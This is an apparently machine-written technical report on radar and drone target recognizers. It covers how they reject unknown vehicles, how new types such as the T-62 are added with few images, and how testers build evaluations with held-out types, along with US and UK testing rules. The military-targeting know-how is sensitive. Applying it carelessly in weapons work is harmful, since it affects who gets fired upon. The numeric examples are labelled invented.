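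Operators who see mostly false alarms may start to clear alarms quickly. If a hurried operator gives a known label to half of the 14 genuine unknowns that the system flagged, 13 of the 20 end up mislabeled, and the share of unknowns caught falls from 70% to 35%.

Operators face growing pressure to hurry. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a Washington hearing that September where critics raised this concern. When a recognizer labels a thousand objects in a few minutes, its operator gets no extra time to check them.

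Sorting the flags can help more than reducing their number. Nobody will attack most of the 1,000 objects, so the operator can start with those that someone intends to fire on. Within that group, the operator should also check objects with confident labels, because the six that passed have confident labels. Grouping images by track would prevent one oddly parked T-72 from producing 30 separate flags.

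### The Tornado and the Patriot

On the night of March 22–23, 2003, a US Patriot air-defense battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

Patriot did this with programmed criteria, not a neural network. According to the British board of inquiry, the criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in service around the world. The Tornado, a friendly aircraft, met them when it began descending toward its base. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In recognizer terms, the missile class covered a large region of feature space that no Iraqi missile occupied, and the Tornado fell within that region.

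The remaining safeguards failed too. The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's equipment. It also found that the battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats, not on identifying false alarms.

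The crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defense. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the crew believed the label, so waiting seemed to risk their lives. A human made the final decision, as most policies require, but based it on a wrong label that the system displayed with no sign of doubt.

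In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. An early military assessment, reported in the following weeks, suggested that the drone had flown too low for the outpost to detect. Initial reports had suggested the reverse error, that the defenders mistook the drone for one of their own returning to base. If the assessment is right, this was a missed detection, and an "unknown" label would not have helped.

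## Adding a new target type in the field

After a recognizer rejects an unfamiliar tank, someone must add that type to its list before it can name the next one. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* describes open-set recognition and class-incremental learning as the two main ways to handle targets outside a fixed list. An army that meets T-62s for the first time needs open-set recognition to reject them as unfamiliar and class-incremental learning to add them to the trained recognizer.

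### From first rejection to known type

Suppose a recognizer that knows the T-72 starts rejecting some T-62s. Adding the T-62 takes seven steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The drone or its ground station stores the rejected images. If the drone crashes before sending them, they are lost.
2. Software groups similar images, as Huang, Gao and colleagues (2024) did with unlabeled radar images in *Novel Category Discovery Without Forgetting for Automatic Target Recognition*. A group may turn out to be T-72s with new cages, or one type may form several groups because it looks different from each side.
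3. An analyst names each group. A wrong name will teach the recognizer the same mistake. Ramirez and colleagues include a human verifier in their proposal for keeping a radar image library up to date.
4. An engineer updates the model, which may make it worse at recognizing the old types.
5. The engineer resets the rejection threshold, because the update changes the scores. This is hard to do with few images.
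6. The engineer tests the new version on old types, the T-62 and vehicles that are still unknown. The result will be too good if the test images show the same few T-62s as the training images.
7. Units install the update. Until all of them have it, two drones may report the same tank differently.

The process also misses every unknown vehicle that the recognizer doesn't reject. In the earlier 1,000-object example, six of the 20 unknown objects got a known label, so no analyst would see them. These six are probably the ones that look most like known types, so a training set built from the other 14 would lack the views in which a T-62 is hardest to tell from a T-72. If the recognizer labels every T-62 as a T-72, the process never starts. Analysts could catch some of these errors by checking a stored random sample of confidently labeled images.

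Setting a threshold that rejects 5% of known images is difficult with only five images of the T-62, because each image is 20% of the total. The engineer may also have needed all five for training, which leaves none for setting the threshold. Inkawhich's tests showed that rejection also becomes less reliable with so few images per type.

### Prototypes and forgetting

Researchers study this kind of update as few-shot class-incremental learning, which *Learning While Inferring* (2026) defines as follows. In the first session, the model learns its base types from many images. Each later session adds N new types with K labeled images of each, a setup called "N-way K-shot". The model must then classify every type seen so far, without retraining on data from earlier sessions.

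The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on old types when a network learns new ones. If an engineer adds the T-62 by training the network only on T-62 images, nothing in the training data preserves the features that identify a T-72.

A common remedy is to freeze the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into features. The engineer runs the K images of the new type through it and averages the results:

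p = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_K) / K

The recognizer averages the network's features over the example images of the new type. This average becomes the type's prototype, and the recognizer assigns each image to the type with the nearest prototype. The update takes very little computation, but it relies on features that the network learned for the old types, and those features may not separate a T-62 from a T-72.

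Adding a type can lower accuracy on the old types even though the network stays the same. Suppose there are only two features, with the T-72 prototype at (0, 0) and the BMP-2 prototype at (0, 6). T-72 images are spread around their prototype in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so the recognizer labels almost all of them correctly. The engineer then adds a T-62 prototype at (2, 0). The boundary between the T-72 and the T-62 is halfway between their prototypes, where the first feature is 1. A T-72 image at (1.5, 0.5) is 1.58 from its own prototype but only 0.71 from the new one, so the recognizer labels it a T-62. About 16% of T-72 images fall on the T-62 side of the boundary, so accuracy on the T-72 drops to about 84%.

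An average of five images is also imprecise. If T-62 images vary as much as T-72 images, the standard error of their average is 0.45 in each direction. If the T-62 prototype lands at (1.55, 0) instead of (2, 0), the system misclassifies 22% of T-72 images as T-62s.

As with the Mahalanobis score, a single average per type suits radar images poorly. Suppose that side views of the T-72 cluster around (−3, 0) and front views around (3, 0). Their average, the T-72 prototype, is (0, 0), where there are no images. If the T-62 prototype is at (4.5, 2), a typical front view of a T-72 is 3 units from the T-72 prototype but only 2.5 from the T-62 prototype, so it would be classified as a T-62. Giving the T-72 two prototypes, one for each cluster, would correct this error.

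The alternative to freezing the network is to retrain it on the new images and stored examples of the old types. The network can then learn new features that separate the two tanks. But someone has to keep the old images, which may be secret, and retraining needs more computation.

Retraining without the old images causes another problem, which *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) calls prototype drift. The features change but the stored prototypes don't, so the recognizer becomes biased toward the newest types. For radar images, *Residual Subspace Prototype Constraint for SAR Target Class-Incremental Recognition* describes a compromise that freezes the main network, trains a small add-on for each update and corrects the outdated prototypes.

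### Results on radar images

Two studies used the same test on MSTAR: *Few-Shot Class-Incremental SAR Target Recognition with a Forward-Compatible Prototype Classifier* (Guan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) and *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues, 2025). The recognizer first learns four vehicle types, including the BMP-2, using 233 to 299 images of each. It then learns six more, including the T-62 and T-72, one per session, using five images of each. The table gives accuracy over all types learned so far.

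| Method | After 4 types | After all 10 types |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each new type alone | 98.9% | 38.1% |
| iCaRL, an older method with stored examples | 92.1% | 54.3% |
| Retraining on all images so far | 98.9% | 67.1% |
| Guan and colleagues | 99.5% | 67.3% |
| Karantaidis and colleagues | 94.6% | 84.0% |

A recognizer that identified its first four types perfectly and none of the new ones would score 39%, because 940 of the 2,426 test images show those four types. Training on each new type alone scored no higher. Retraining on all the types together avoids forgetting but reached only 67%, so much of the difficulty in this test comes from having just five images of each new type.

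Karantaidis and colleagues achieved much higher accuracy with the five images. Their system expands the features into 10,000 random combinations and calculates prototypes that account for how these combinations vary together. It uses two feature networks but still reached 81.7% with only one, so most of its advantage probably comes from how it calculates prototypes. However, it started about five points below the best methods on the first four types.

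Overall accuracy can be high even when a recognizer fails on new types. *Consistency-Driven Calibration and Matching for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) therefore also uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on old and new types. If a recognizer is 95% accurate on old types and 20% accurate on new ones, the harmonic mean is 33%. Neither MSTAR study gives separate final percentages for old and new types. If accuracy on the old types had stayed at its starting level, accuracy on the new ones would be about 47% in Guan and colleagues' study and 77% in Karantaidis and colleagues' study. Guan and colleagues note that most methods did well on the old types but failed on the new ones.

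Similar vehicles occupy overlapping regions of feature space in these tests, much as in the two-dimensional example. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental SAR Target Recognition via Orthogonal Distributed Features*, found that after ordinary fine-tuning, the features of the T-62, a bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun overlapped so much that the network could hardly tell them apart. Training the network to give each type's features their own direction raised final accuracy from 50.5% to 64.8%, but the four types still overlapped somewhat.

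More images of the new types don't prevent a loss of accuracy on the old ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Center Prototype Feature Distribution Reconstruction for Class-Incremental SAR Target Recognition*, used 232 to 299 images of each new vehicle and a frozen feature extractor. For each update, they generated artificial features around the stored prototypes of old types and trained the classifier on these and the new images. After six additions, accuracy on the four original vehicles had fallen by 35.6 points with one prototype per type and 19.8 points with ten. It fell by 36.4 points with iCaRL, but the comparison is uneven because their method also used radar data that iCaRL didn't have.

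Adding the six vehicles in two batches of three reduced the loss to 14.9 points, so it may be worth waiting to add several types at once if the delay is acceptable. Each update session took 0.6 minutes on one graphics card, but collecting and labeling the images in the field would take far longer.

Accuracy fell by only 5.8 points when Zhang, Wu and colleagues added seven aircraft types to ten MSTAR vehicles in three sessions. Aircraft look less like tanks than other vehicles do, but the aircraft images also came from a different radar, which makes them easier to separate. In *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with 17 types of vehicles and aircraft and added seven more aircraft one at a time. Their method's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 76.5%, while four rival methods ended between 71.6% and 75.5%. One rival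 lost only six points, but it had started at 81%.

Conditions in the field would be harder. In the five-image MSTAR tests, the researchers picked the images at random from views all around the vehicle, then tested on images of the same individual vehicle at almost the same radar angle. A drone may get all five images from one side in a single pass. The tests also include only types the recognizer has learned, so they don't show whether it would still reject another unknown tank after learning the T-62. Zhang, Wu and colleagues leave that to future work.

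### Choosing what to label

An analyst can't label everything a drone records. Active learning picks the images for the analyst to label that would improve the model most, often those the model classifies with the least confidence. Open-set active learning does this when the collection also contains unknown target types.

*Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (Lyu and Beksi, 2026) uses two networks. The first gives each unlabeled image an energy score and discards those above a threshold as probably unknown. The second ranks the remaining images by uncertainty and energy, and a person labels those at the top. Both networks then retrain on the enlarged labeled set, and the cycle repeats. The method outperformed earlier ones on three photo collections and one collection of 3D shapes.

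This design is meant to avoid labeling images of unknown types, but an analyst looking for new vehicles needs those images labeled. The same energy could instead be used to rank the least familiar images first. The training would need care, because in each cycle the first network treats the highest-energy images as unknown and learns to raise their energy further. If those images included T-72s with cages, the network would learn to separate a known tank from the known types.

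A military version could divide the analyst's time among unfamiliar images, images labeled as known types with low confidence, and a random sample of those labeled with high confidence. Only the random sample is likely to include a T-62 that the recognizer mislabels as a T-72 with high confidence.

### New emitters, one signal at a time

A receiver may need to recognize a new transmitter again before any analyst has named it. *Online Specific Emitter Identification via Collision-Alleviated Signal Hash* describes a system that does this without retraining. One part of its network decides whether a signal comes from a transmitter in the training data. Another part is trained to turn every signal from the same transmitter into the same string of binary digits. The system combines the two results into a code and looks it up in a table. If the code isn't there, the system adds it as a new transmitter.

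This lets the system tell two new transmitters apart instead of reporting both as "unknown". Forgetting isn't a problem because the network doesn't change. On two public sets of real recordings, accuracy was at least 8.55% higher than with earlier methods when the system had no examples of the new transmitters, and at least 6.08% higher when it had a few.

Noise could fill the table with entries for transmitters that don't exist. Suppose a code has 16 digits and noise flips each one 1% of the time. About 15% of signals would then get a wrong code, and the system would record each wrong code not yet in the table as a new transmitter. Waiting for several signals with the same code would prevent most of these false entries, but would delay the report of a radar that transmits only briefly.

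### Updating models in Ukraine

Ukraine collects enough combat footage to make frequent updates possible, though most public information about this comes from officials. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*, the Defence Ministry has opened a platform, Avengers Labs, where Ukrainian defense companies can train models on drone footage of Russian targets. In a statement carried by LexisNexis, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov described constantly updated datasets with millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. He said the platform lets others train models without receiving sensitive data.

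In March 2026, Ukraine opened a portal that gives allied governments and defense companies access to more than two million hours of combat footage, a collection that grows by more than five terabytes a day (Ritters, 2026, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*). At 25 frames per second, two million hours is 180 billion frames. The five million frames in Avengers Labs would be about 0.003% of that. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so nobody needs to label them all, but a new vehicle could easily go unnoticed in the rest.

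Constant updates to the data don't necessarily reach the models in use, and there is little public information about how often developers retrain them or who approves a new version. The ministry's *Defense AI Center "A1"* describes a center meant to shorten the path from battlefield experience to technical solutions, but this goal doesn't specify how often models are retrained. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports yearly audits of the data platform, but these check its security, not whether a model recognizes its targets. Security matters because training images can reveal where units operate and how they choose targets, as a developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard warns in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

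Hale (2026) reports in *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. The amount of footage is not evidence of how well the models will work or how quickly the company could add a new vehicle. In an independent assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War was skeptical about how far AI drones had come on either side, but the assessment predates the data portal by nine months.

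## Building a test that contains unknown targets

Before a unit installs or updates a recognizer, someone should check how it handles vehicles that aren't on its list. A tester can't collect images of a vehicle that nobody knows about, so the test has to use known vehicles that aren't on the list.

### Confusers and held-out types

Researchers usually test with target types held out of training. Military testers also use confusers, objects that are not targets but may look enough like them to fool a recognizer.

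*MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) reports that the MSTAR program tested its recognizers regularly and independently for three years. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a public test with confusers that the Air Force Research Laboratory later built from the program's images. The targets are eight types of combat vehicle, and the confusers are a bulldozer, a truck and SLICY, a set of test reflectors. Each ready-made test, or "mission", has 120 image chips. The two missions with the most confusers each contain 48 targets, 36 confusers and 36 chips of background.

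The system under test only has to decide whether each chip shows a target and give a probability. Mistaking a T-62 for a T-72 would not change the score, because both are targets. Most MSTAR research counts the same bulldozer and truck among the ten known types, so whether a vehicle is "unknown" depends on the test design.

The test is meant for systems that learn during use, so after each chip the software gives the system feedback on whether its answer was right. The confusers are therefore new only at first. The truck and bulldozer first appear in the sixth mission, and a system that has run the first five has already received feedback on 48 SLICY images.

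### A ladder from near to far

A useful test includes unknowns at several distances from the known types, plus known types that have changed. For a recognizer that knows the T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-70, it could include:

| Test input | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known type, changed | T-72 with fuel drums | T-72 |
| Close relative | T-62 | Unknown |
| Other military vehicle | Anti-aircraft gun | Unknown |
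| Civilian vehicle | Bulldozer | Unknown |
| Background object | Small building, tree | Unknown |
| Not a radar scene | Noise, handwritten digits | Unknown |

The background objects should be ones that a detector has mistaken for vehicles. Wise and colleagues ran a detector over 100 scenes without targets and got about 1,160 target-like chips. Of these, 345 showed isolated man-made objects, such as small buildings, and 310 showed natural ones, such as trees and rocks.

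The results need a separate row for each group of unknowns, because an average can hide failures on the hard ones. With 25 images per type and outlier exposure, Inkawhich's recognizer had an average AUROC of 93% over five groups of unknowns, but 84% for the held-out vehicles.

A tester also shouldn't judge by eye how close an unknown target is to the known ones. Kong and colleagues found that a neural network trained on radar images can represent a T-62 tank much like a bulldozer or a truck. It would be better to rank unknown targets by their distance from the known ones in the features of a network separate from the one being tested.

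### Keeping the unknowns unknown

The unknown types in a test must play no part in training, tuning or setting the threshold, which is hard to ensure. If the T-62 is an unknown type, it could still appear among the auxiliary images for outlier exposure or in the large collection used to pretrain the network. An engineer could also choose between two scores by checking which one rejects the T-62 better, or pick the threshold using the unknown test images, as Lee and Kim did.

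Testing many settings on the same held-out types can also inflate the best score. Suppose an engineer tests ten settings on three held-out types, and each setting would reject 70% of all unknown types. Any one setting has a 34% chance of rejecting all three. If the settings succeed or fail independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one rejects all three. In practice the settings would behave somewhat alike, which lowers this figure, but the best setting's score would still overstate how well it rejects unknown types.

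The remedy is to use two separate groups of unknown target types. Engineers can use the first group freely during development. The tester keeps the second group secret and uses it once, after the engineers have chosen the final threshold.

MSTAR can no longer provide a secret group because its images have been public since the 1990s. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf call evaluation on it unrealistic for this reason. They also counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 versions with changed conditions, so researchers can easily pick a favorable one.

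### Counting types instead of images

The Air Force test has about 2,000 images of its three confusers at depression angles of 15° to 17°. Because the images show only three objects, rejecting all of them would show only that a recognizer can reject one bulldozer, one truck and one set of reflectors.

Suppose that a share p of all unknown types would get past a recognizer. If a tester draws n types at random, the chance that the recognizer rejects all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is the 95% upper bound:

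upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Unknown types tested, all rejected | Share of types that might still get through |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 29 | up to 10% |
| 59 | up to 5% |
| 299 | up to 1% |

If one of ten types gets through, the bound rises from 26% to 39%.

A recognizer may reject some images of an unknown type and accept others, so the tester has to decide beforehand what share of accepted images counts as missing the type. For example, the tester could count a type as missed if more than 20% of its images receive a known label. More images of a T-62 help to measure that percentage for the T-62, but they don't show how the recognizer will handle a different type of tank.

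Pooling the images hides this uncertainty. Suppose a recognizer rejects 98% of the images of one type, 95% of a second and 20% of a third, with 270 images of each. The average is 71%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points if all 810 images count as independent samples, but 25 points if only the three types do.

Openness, the measure from the first section, counts types only in proportion to each other:

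openness = 1 − √[2 × types in training / (types to identify + types in test)]

The table compares ways of splitting two radar datasets, assuming that the recognizer rejects every unknown type.

| Dataset | Known types | Unknown types | Openness | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 9 | 1 | 3% | 95% |
| MSTAR | 7 | 3 | 9% | 63% |
| MSTAR | 5 | 5 | 18% | 45% |
| MSTAR | 3 | 7 | 32% | 35% |
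| ATRNet-STAR | 20 | 20 | 18% | 14% |

The third and last rows have the same openness, but the last provides much stronger evidence.

Rotating which types are held out and averaging the results makes the estimate depend less on one lucky choice. There are 120 ways to hold out three of the ten MSTAR vehicles, but together they still cover only ten types, so the bound can't fall below 26%. Each rotation also tests a recognizer with a different training set from the one that will enter service.

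Even these bounds are optimistic, because nobody draws test types at random. Testers use vehicles they can borrow, buy or capture, which rarely include an enemy's newest launcher. A detector also tends to perform similarly on related vehicles, so ten Soviet designs provide less evidence than ten independent draws. The bound also applies to the share of vehicle types, not the share of encounters. If most of the unknown vehicles on a front are T-62s, the result for that type matters more than the rest.

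### Where more types could come from

ATRNet-STAR, in the last row of the table, is the largest public set of radar images of vehicles. Liu, Li and colleagues collected it at China's National University of Defense Technology (*ATRNet-STAR*, 2025) to replace MSTAR, which more than half of radar target recognition studies still relied on. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two radar bands. The official count is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

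Known and unknown types should come from the same sensor. If a recognizer were trained on the ten MSTAR vehicles and tested with all 40 ATRNet-STAR types as unknowns, rejecting every unknown type would bring the bound down to 7%. But the ATRNet-STAR images come from a different radar with at least twice the resolution, so the recognizer could reject them based on differences between the radars alone.

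Simulation can supply more types than any test range. Liu and colleagues list a simulated collection, IRIS-SAR, with 355 types of aircraft, ship and vehicle. If a tester simulates both the known and the unknown types, the recognizer can't tell them apart by whether an image is simulated. The result then applies only to simulated images, so the tester has to check it against some measured ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a simulation can give inaccurate results if it omits features of the real environment, especially for trained models, which may depend on details that people would consider irrelevant.

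### Rejected for the ground it stands on

A held-out vehicle can be unfamiliar because of the ground around it rather than the vehicle itself. With the vehicles blanked out, the network in Shaya's test still named the correct type 73% of the time on MSTAR and 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR, where guessing among the 40 types would score 2.5%. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the ground even more, scoring 79% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR.

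The ground around a vehicle helped the network identify it only in the training scenes. Accuracy on complete images fell from 96.8% in those scenes to 22.8% in new ones. Blanking out everything except the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background had been causing some of the errors.

Shaya's networks could not output "unknown", so the effect on rejection described here is an inference. If a network's features describe the ground as well as the vehicle, a held-out T-62 may get a low familiarity score because it was imaged on ground where no other vehicle was. The test would count this as a correct rejection. In the field, the same recognizer might accept a T-62 on familiar ground and reject a T-72, a known target, on new ground.

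One popular MSTAR split, which treats the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as known and the other seven types as unknown, looks especially vulnerable because it also largely separates the images by collection site. Wise and colleagues report that the images come from two collections, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. In the standard tests, the images of the three known types come from Alabama and those of most of the other types come from Florida. That separation may partly explain why the best prototype method in the earlier comparison did worse when the researchers chose the known types at random, although those trials differed in other ways too.

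Invented numbers show how an ordinary test could miss the problem. The table gives the share of images that a recognizer accepts as known.

| | Ground from the training images | New ground |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle | 95% | 30% |
| Unknown vehicle | 80% | 10% |

If every unknown vehicle is on different ground from the known vehicles, the test fills only the top left and bottom right cells. The tester would report that the recognizer accepts 95% of known vehicles and rejects 90% of unknown ones. The other two cells show that the recognizer reacts mostly to the ground.

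Shaya recommends simple controls for accuracy, and a tester can adapt them to rejection:

1. Blank out the vehicle in every chip, train a recognizer on the blanked images of known types, and check whether it can still separate known from held-out types. If the ground gives nothing away, the AUROC should be near 50%.
2. Blank out the ground instead and repeat the test. Rejection should remain about as good as with complete images.
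3. Paste vehicles onto each other's ground to fill the two missing cells. Pasting leaves traces of its own, so some known vehicles should also go onto the ground of other known types for comparison.
4. If the vehicles aren't centered, train a recognizer on the outline of the blanked square alone. In Shaya's version this identified 5.2% of ATRNet-STAR images, so a vehicle's position gave away very little.

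The blanked square must be the same size for every vehicle, or it will reveal how large the vehicle was. A new collection could avoid most of this work by parking each known and unknown vehicle in the same spots in turn.

Test designers also need to consider viewing angles. In Shaya's experiment, ten of forty target types lacked training images at one angle. The network assigned 26% of those ten types' images to the other thirty types when the gap was 15°, 69% when it was 30° and 90% when it was 45°. Its accuracy on the thirty was 69% to 86%. A test that included only the thirty would make the network look competent, even though it misnamed most images of the other ten at gaps of 30° and 45°.

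### What official testers require

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to withhold an independent test set from developers. This set must share no "instance" with the training data, but it can include the same types of target, so a new photograph of a T-72 would satisfy the rule even if the training data already included other photographs of T-72s.

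The independent set must also contain out-of-distribution samples. Their stated purpose is to show robustness to changing operational and environmental conditions, which this report calls new-condition shift. A tester could include unknown target types among these samples, but the manual doesn't mention this. It lists accuracy, precision and recall as example measures and calls for programs to explain how they will tailor additional measures to the mission. It doesn't require programs to measure how often a system rejects unknown targets.

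Precision would reveal some of the problem, but only if the test contains T-62s, because each T-62 labeled as a T-72 lowers the precision of the T-72 label. The manual also excludes generative AI for now, which appears to leave out the larger vision-language models that generate text.

Guidebooks explain how to meet the requirements set out in manuals, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity. The 2025 guidebook's section on classification covers accuracy, precision, recall, F1 scores and ROC curves, but not how often a system rejects unknowns. It advises setting aside 10% to 30% of the data for testing and checking that the portions are statistically similar. This is sensible for measuring accuracy on known types, but a test set that closely resembles the training set contains no unknown types. Elsewhere the guidebook includes two questions that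 could each lead a tester to try unknown vehicles. The first is whether a dataset's labels include every category relevant to the mission, and the second is whether anyone has tested the system's ability to detect its own undesired behavior.

The Pentagon also offers JATIC, a free collection of open test tools. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from CDAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, lists tools that split datasets without bias across subgroups, look for wrong labels and alter images to test robustness. DataEval, one of the tools best suited to this problem, can find correlations in a dataset that may lead a model to learn shortcuts, according to OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*. A tester who recorded the site of every MSTAR image could use DataEval to show that target type and site are correlated.

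DataEval also includes a nearest-neighbor detector, which by default measures an image's average distance to the ten closest reference images. A tester could use it to rank candidate unknowns from near to far. These tools help build and check a test, but whoever writes the requirements still has to decide what rejection rate is good enough.

British rules are similar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. Requirements must describe the operating context and should include "meaningful measures of acceptable performance". Projects must also analyze the hazards that AI introduces, and labeling an unknown vehicle as a target would be an obvious one to list. Its rules on requirements and data don't specify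 how often a system must reject unknown objects. A second part gives more detailed guidance but is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a training tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory.

A program can therefore write an unknown-rejection rate into its own requirements, but these rules don't oblige it to. The U.S. office best placed to insist on such a rate, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. It issued the 2024 manual and oversees the testing of major weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025 that he said would save $300 million a year. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the cuts. The order left it with 30 civilian and 15 military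 staff.

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Some of the remaining staff had to cover programs outside their expertise. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A recognizer's poor handling of unknown vehicles could easily be one of these shortfalls, since a program can meet the written rules without measuring it.

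### One recognizer's test report

The invented report below is for a recognizer that can identify ten vehicle types. The engineers set its threshold to reject 5% of known vehicles, then gave it to a tester who had 200 images of each of 20 unknown types, all kept hidden from the engineers. An unknown type counts as getting through if the recognizer gives a known label to more than 20% of its images.

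| Test group | Types | Correct label | Wrong label | Rejected | Types that got through | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, familiar conditions | 10 | 93% | 2% | 5% | – | – |
| Known, new equipment | 10 | 74% | 5% | 21% | – | – |
| Known, new angle | 10 | 52% | 14% | 34% | – | – |
| Close relatives | 6 | – | 42% | 58% | 4 | 94% |
| Other military vehicles | 6 | – | 11% | 89% | 1 | 58% |
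| Civilian vehicles | 8 | – | 3% | 97% | 0 | 31% |
| Background objects | – | – | 1% | 99% | – | – |

The test's openness is 29%, and the recognizer rejects 83% of the images of unknown vehicles. Reporting only those two figures would omit that the recognizer accepts four of the close relatives, and that a new angle causes about seven times as many false rejections as familiar conditions.

The bounds are wide even for civilian vehicles, where the recognizer made few mistakes, because eight types is a small sample. The tester should list all 20 types with the rate for each, so that readers can see whether the close relatives the recognizer wrongly accepted were tanks or personnel carriers. The tester should also report the results of the background controls, the source of the threshold, and whether any of the 20 types appeared in earlier training data.

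The chance that a label is right in the field depends on the mix of objects there, as in the earlier 1,000-object example, so the table alone can't give it. If 10% of the objects in an area are close relatives and the rest are known vehicles in familiar conditions, 93% of the recognizer's labels will be correct. If half are close relatives, only 68% will be. Sandia National Laboratories noted the same limit in one of its older radar recognizers, which couldn't calculate its confidence correctly without knowing the ratio of targets to confusers. Someone who knows the area has to supply that ratio, in addition to the rates a tester can measure.
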